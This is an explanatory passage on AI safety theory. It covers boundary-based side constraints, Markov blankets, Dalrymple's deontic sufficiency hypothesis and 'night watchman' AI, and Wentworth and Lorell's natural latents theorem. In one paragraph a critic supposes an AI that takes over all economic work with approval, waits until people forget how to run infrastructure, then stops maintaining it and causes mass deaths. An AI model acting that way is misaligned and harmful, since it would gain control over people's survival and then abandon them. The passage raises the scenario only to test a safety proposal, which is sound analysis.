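Boundaries offer another way to avoid listing harms. In a 2022 series of posts on boundaries, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes living systems as things that maintain a boundary between themselves and the rest of the world. His examples include cell membranes, skin, the fence around a family's yard and the borders of a country. Much of what people call harm involves forcing a way through such a boundary, as when a bullet pierces skin, a burglar breaks through a door or an army invades a country.

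The mathematical version uses a Markov blanket, a term from probability theory. A set of variables is a Markov blanket for a system if, once someone knows their values, learning about the outside says nothing more about the inside. For a body that changes over time, the condition is roughly

I(inside next; outside now | inside now, boundary now) = 0

I stands for mutual information, the measure that Kumar and Garrabrant used for audits. When a needle goes through the skin, the condition fails because the syringe's present contents help predict what will be in the blood a minute later, even for someone who already knows the present state of the blood and the skin. The size of I could then measure how badly something has violated the boundary, and its formula has no term for pain or rights.

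By itself, though, the condition is too easy to meet. Physical influences travel at a limited speed, so any closed shell of reasonable thickness screens its inside from its outside for a short enough time, even if it encloses unrelated objects or only part of one. Skin differs from such a shell because it keeps most things out for years and the body repairs it. A useful definition has to specify a timescale and include some property like lasting protection or self-repair.

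### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple, who suggested keeping music below 80 decibels as a sufficient bound, hopes that boundaries can supply a more general one. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis, so called because it concerns rules about what a system may not do, holds that people can find an understandable set of features for which "all these features being near 0 implies high probability of existential safety".

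The features describe possible histories of the world in a mathematical model. Each has a value of zero or less, and Dalrymple's main candidates are violations of boundaries, where zero means no violation. Existential safety means, roughly, that humanity survives. He also hypothesizes that technology within reach could keep the features at zero. In the terms used for physical bounds, he claims that the set of permitted histories is almost free of catastrophes and isn't empty.

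He is looking for a rule that demands much less than everything people would endorse on reflection, but more than "don't kill everyone".

Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple expects such a rule to protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer. A knife or a virus enters the body from outside, whereas a tumour grows from the patient's own cells, and treating it means crossing the body's boundary. This is a serious limitation for an AI meant to look after people. It matters much less for the aspirin plant, whose side constraint covers only what the plant does. If the plant releases a solvent that causes cancer, the rule still applies, because the solvent crosses a boundary when somebody breathes it in.

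Some deaths involve no unusual boundary crossing. A nitrogen leak can suffocate people even though they breathe in nitrogen all day. The AI "night watchman" that Dalrymple has described would partly address such cases. It would judge the world by its worst-off citizen, counting both violations of that person's boundaries and any shortfall from a basic level of natural resources. Air would presumably be one of those resources. But someone has to set the basic level, just as someone has to choose the default in the formal definitions of harm.

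The night watchman also has a goal rather than a side constraint. It might have to forcibly cross other people's boundaries to protect the worst-off citizen, and Nozick's constraints rule out that kind of trade.

### Which boundaries, and whose consent

A surgeon and an attacker can make the same cut with the same knife, but the patient has consented only to the surgeon's. Consent is a fact about minds and institutions, and it can be complicated, since a patient may be unconscious, four years old, or badly informed about the risks. A rule that ignored consent would forbid surgery, vaccination and dentistry. If the rule makes an exception for consent, the system needs some way to tell when people have given it.

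Somebody also has to decide which boundaries count. Every bacterium has a membrane, which some antibiotics destroy. Tumours and wasps' nests also have boundaries of a sort. Critch's fences and frontiers are harder cases, because people have fought wars over where a frontier is. Dalrymple's night watchman protects the boundaries of "citizens", but that settles which boundaries count only after people have decided who the citizens are.

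One critic of the plan argued that no finite set of such rules would ensure that humanity survives. Suppose an AI takes over all the work in the economy with everyone's approval, waits until nobody remembers how to run a power station or a waterworks, and then stops maintaining the machines. Enormous numbers of people die, though the AI hasn't touched anyone. A defender replied that the AI had in effect promised to keep people alive, and that breaking a promise others have built their lives on takes something from them and so violates a boundary.

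The reply relies on a very broad sense of "boundary", since a promise has no membrane and recognising a promise requires knowing what people expect from each other. The objection is therefore strong against boundaries as a complete safety rule. It is weaker against Dalrymple's actual proposal, which he expects to be enough for a few weeks, because people don't forget how to run a power station in that time. It is weaker still against a system that designs one chemical process and then stops.

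### Concepts that different minds might share

Dalrymple's optimism rests partly on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed. Under this hypothesis, the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same high-level concepts. For example, any intelligent observer of a forest would find it useful to keep track of trees, whatever the observer wanted, so the concept of a tree isn't a human invention.

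Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out conditions under which one mind can be sure that another mind's model contains its concept. A latent is a variable that a mind uses to explain what it observes but doesn't observe directly. It is natural, for two or more parts of the world, if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once someone knows the latent, the parts reveal nothing more about each other.
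- **Redundancy:** someone can work out the latent from any one of the parts alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed box is an example. It is redundant because a thermometer in any corner gives nearly the same reading. It also mediates between the corners because, once the temperature is known, knowing the exact motion of the molecules in one corner doesn't help predict their motion in another.

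Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has latents that fully explain how the parts are related. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that Bob's latents determine hers, whatever latents he uses, if and only if hers are natural. Natural latents can be read from either part alone, so they contain only information the parts share. Bob's latents must contain all of that shared information to explain how the parts are related, so they determine Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either part as his latent, so Alice can have this guarantee only if her latents can be read from either part alone.

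The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results nearly always agree, and on average the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

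None of their examples is an organism, but one might qualify. Between breakfast and dinner, the molecules in a person's blood mix thoroughly, while the arrangement of bones and organs hardly changes. Someone could work out that arrangement from a scan at either time, and it accounts for most of what they could learn about the evening's body from the morning's. "The same body, still in one piece" might therefore be close to a natural latent. If it is, the chemist could form the concept of an intact organism without anyone explaining why it matters.

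Wentworth and Lorell mention several kinds of evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could refer to. Researchers have found structures inside neural networks that seem to represent human concepts. They can also sometimes graft part of one network onto another, or merge two networks, and the result still works, which suggests that separately trained networks represent things in similar ways.

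This evidence is encouraging, but it bears only indirectly on an AI without human models. Babies share a brain design and a way of life with the adults who teach them. The networks mostly learned from text that people wrote and photographs that people took, usually with the object of interest in the center, so their agreement may come from the structure of the world or from human choices about what to describe and photograph. A better test would be to train a network only on physical measurements, such as the movements of matter in a pond, and see whether it represents the fish.

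The theorem also has limits. Natural latents don't exist for every pair of things, and even when one does, Alice has to find out which part of Bob's model corresponds to it. They must also make the same predictions, and a chemist who had never heard of humans would make poor predictions about a town.

Being natural doesn't make something important, either. A boulder keeps its shape over a day more reliably than a person does, but that doesn't make the boulder matter more. If Kosoy is right that "undesirable side effects" is not a natural concept, the hypothesis may help define "intact" without helping to define "unacceptable".

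A rule that the aspirin plant must leave every organism intact would stop it from disinfecting its own waste water. But engineers could narrow the rule to organisms whose genome is close to a given one. They would not have to describe people, much as a customer can identify a human protein by its amino acid sequence. If "organism" and "intact" are natural concepts, the chemist could apply this constraint, but still not "tasty" or "low supply-chain risk". The constraint here would be more neutral than many targets. It would forbid the plant to poison, burn or crush anyone in the town but, like a ban on injury alone, it would not protect their houses.
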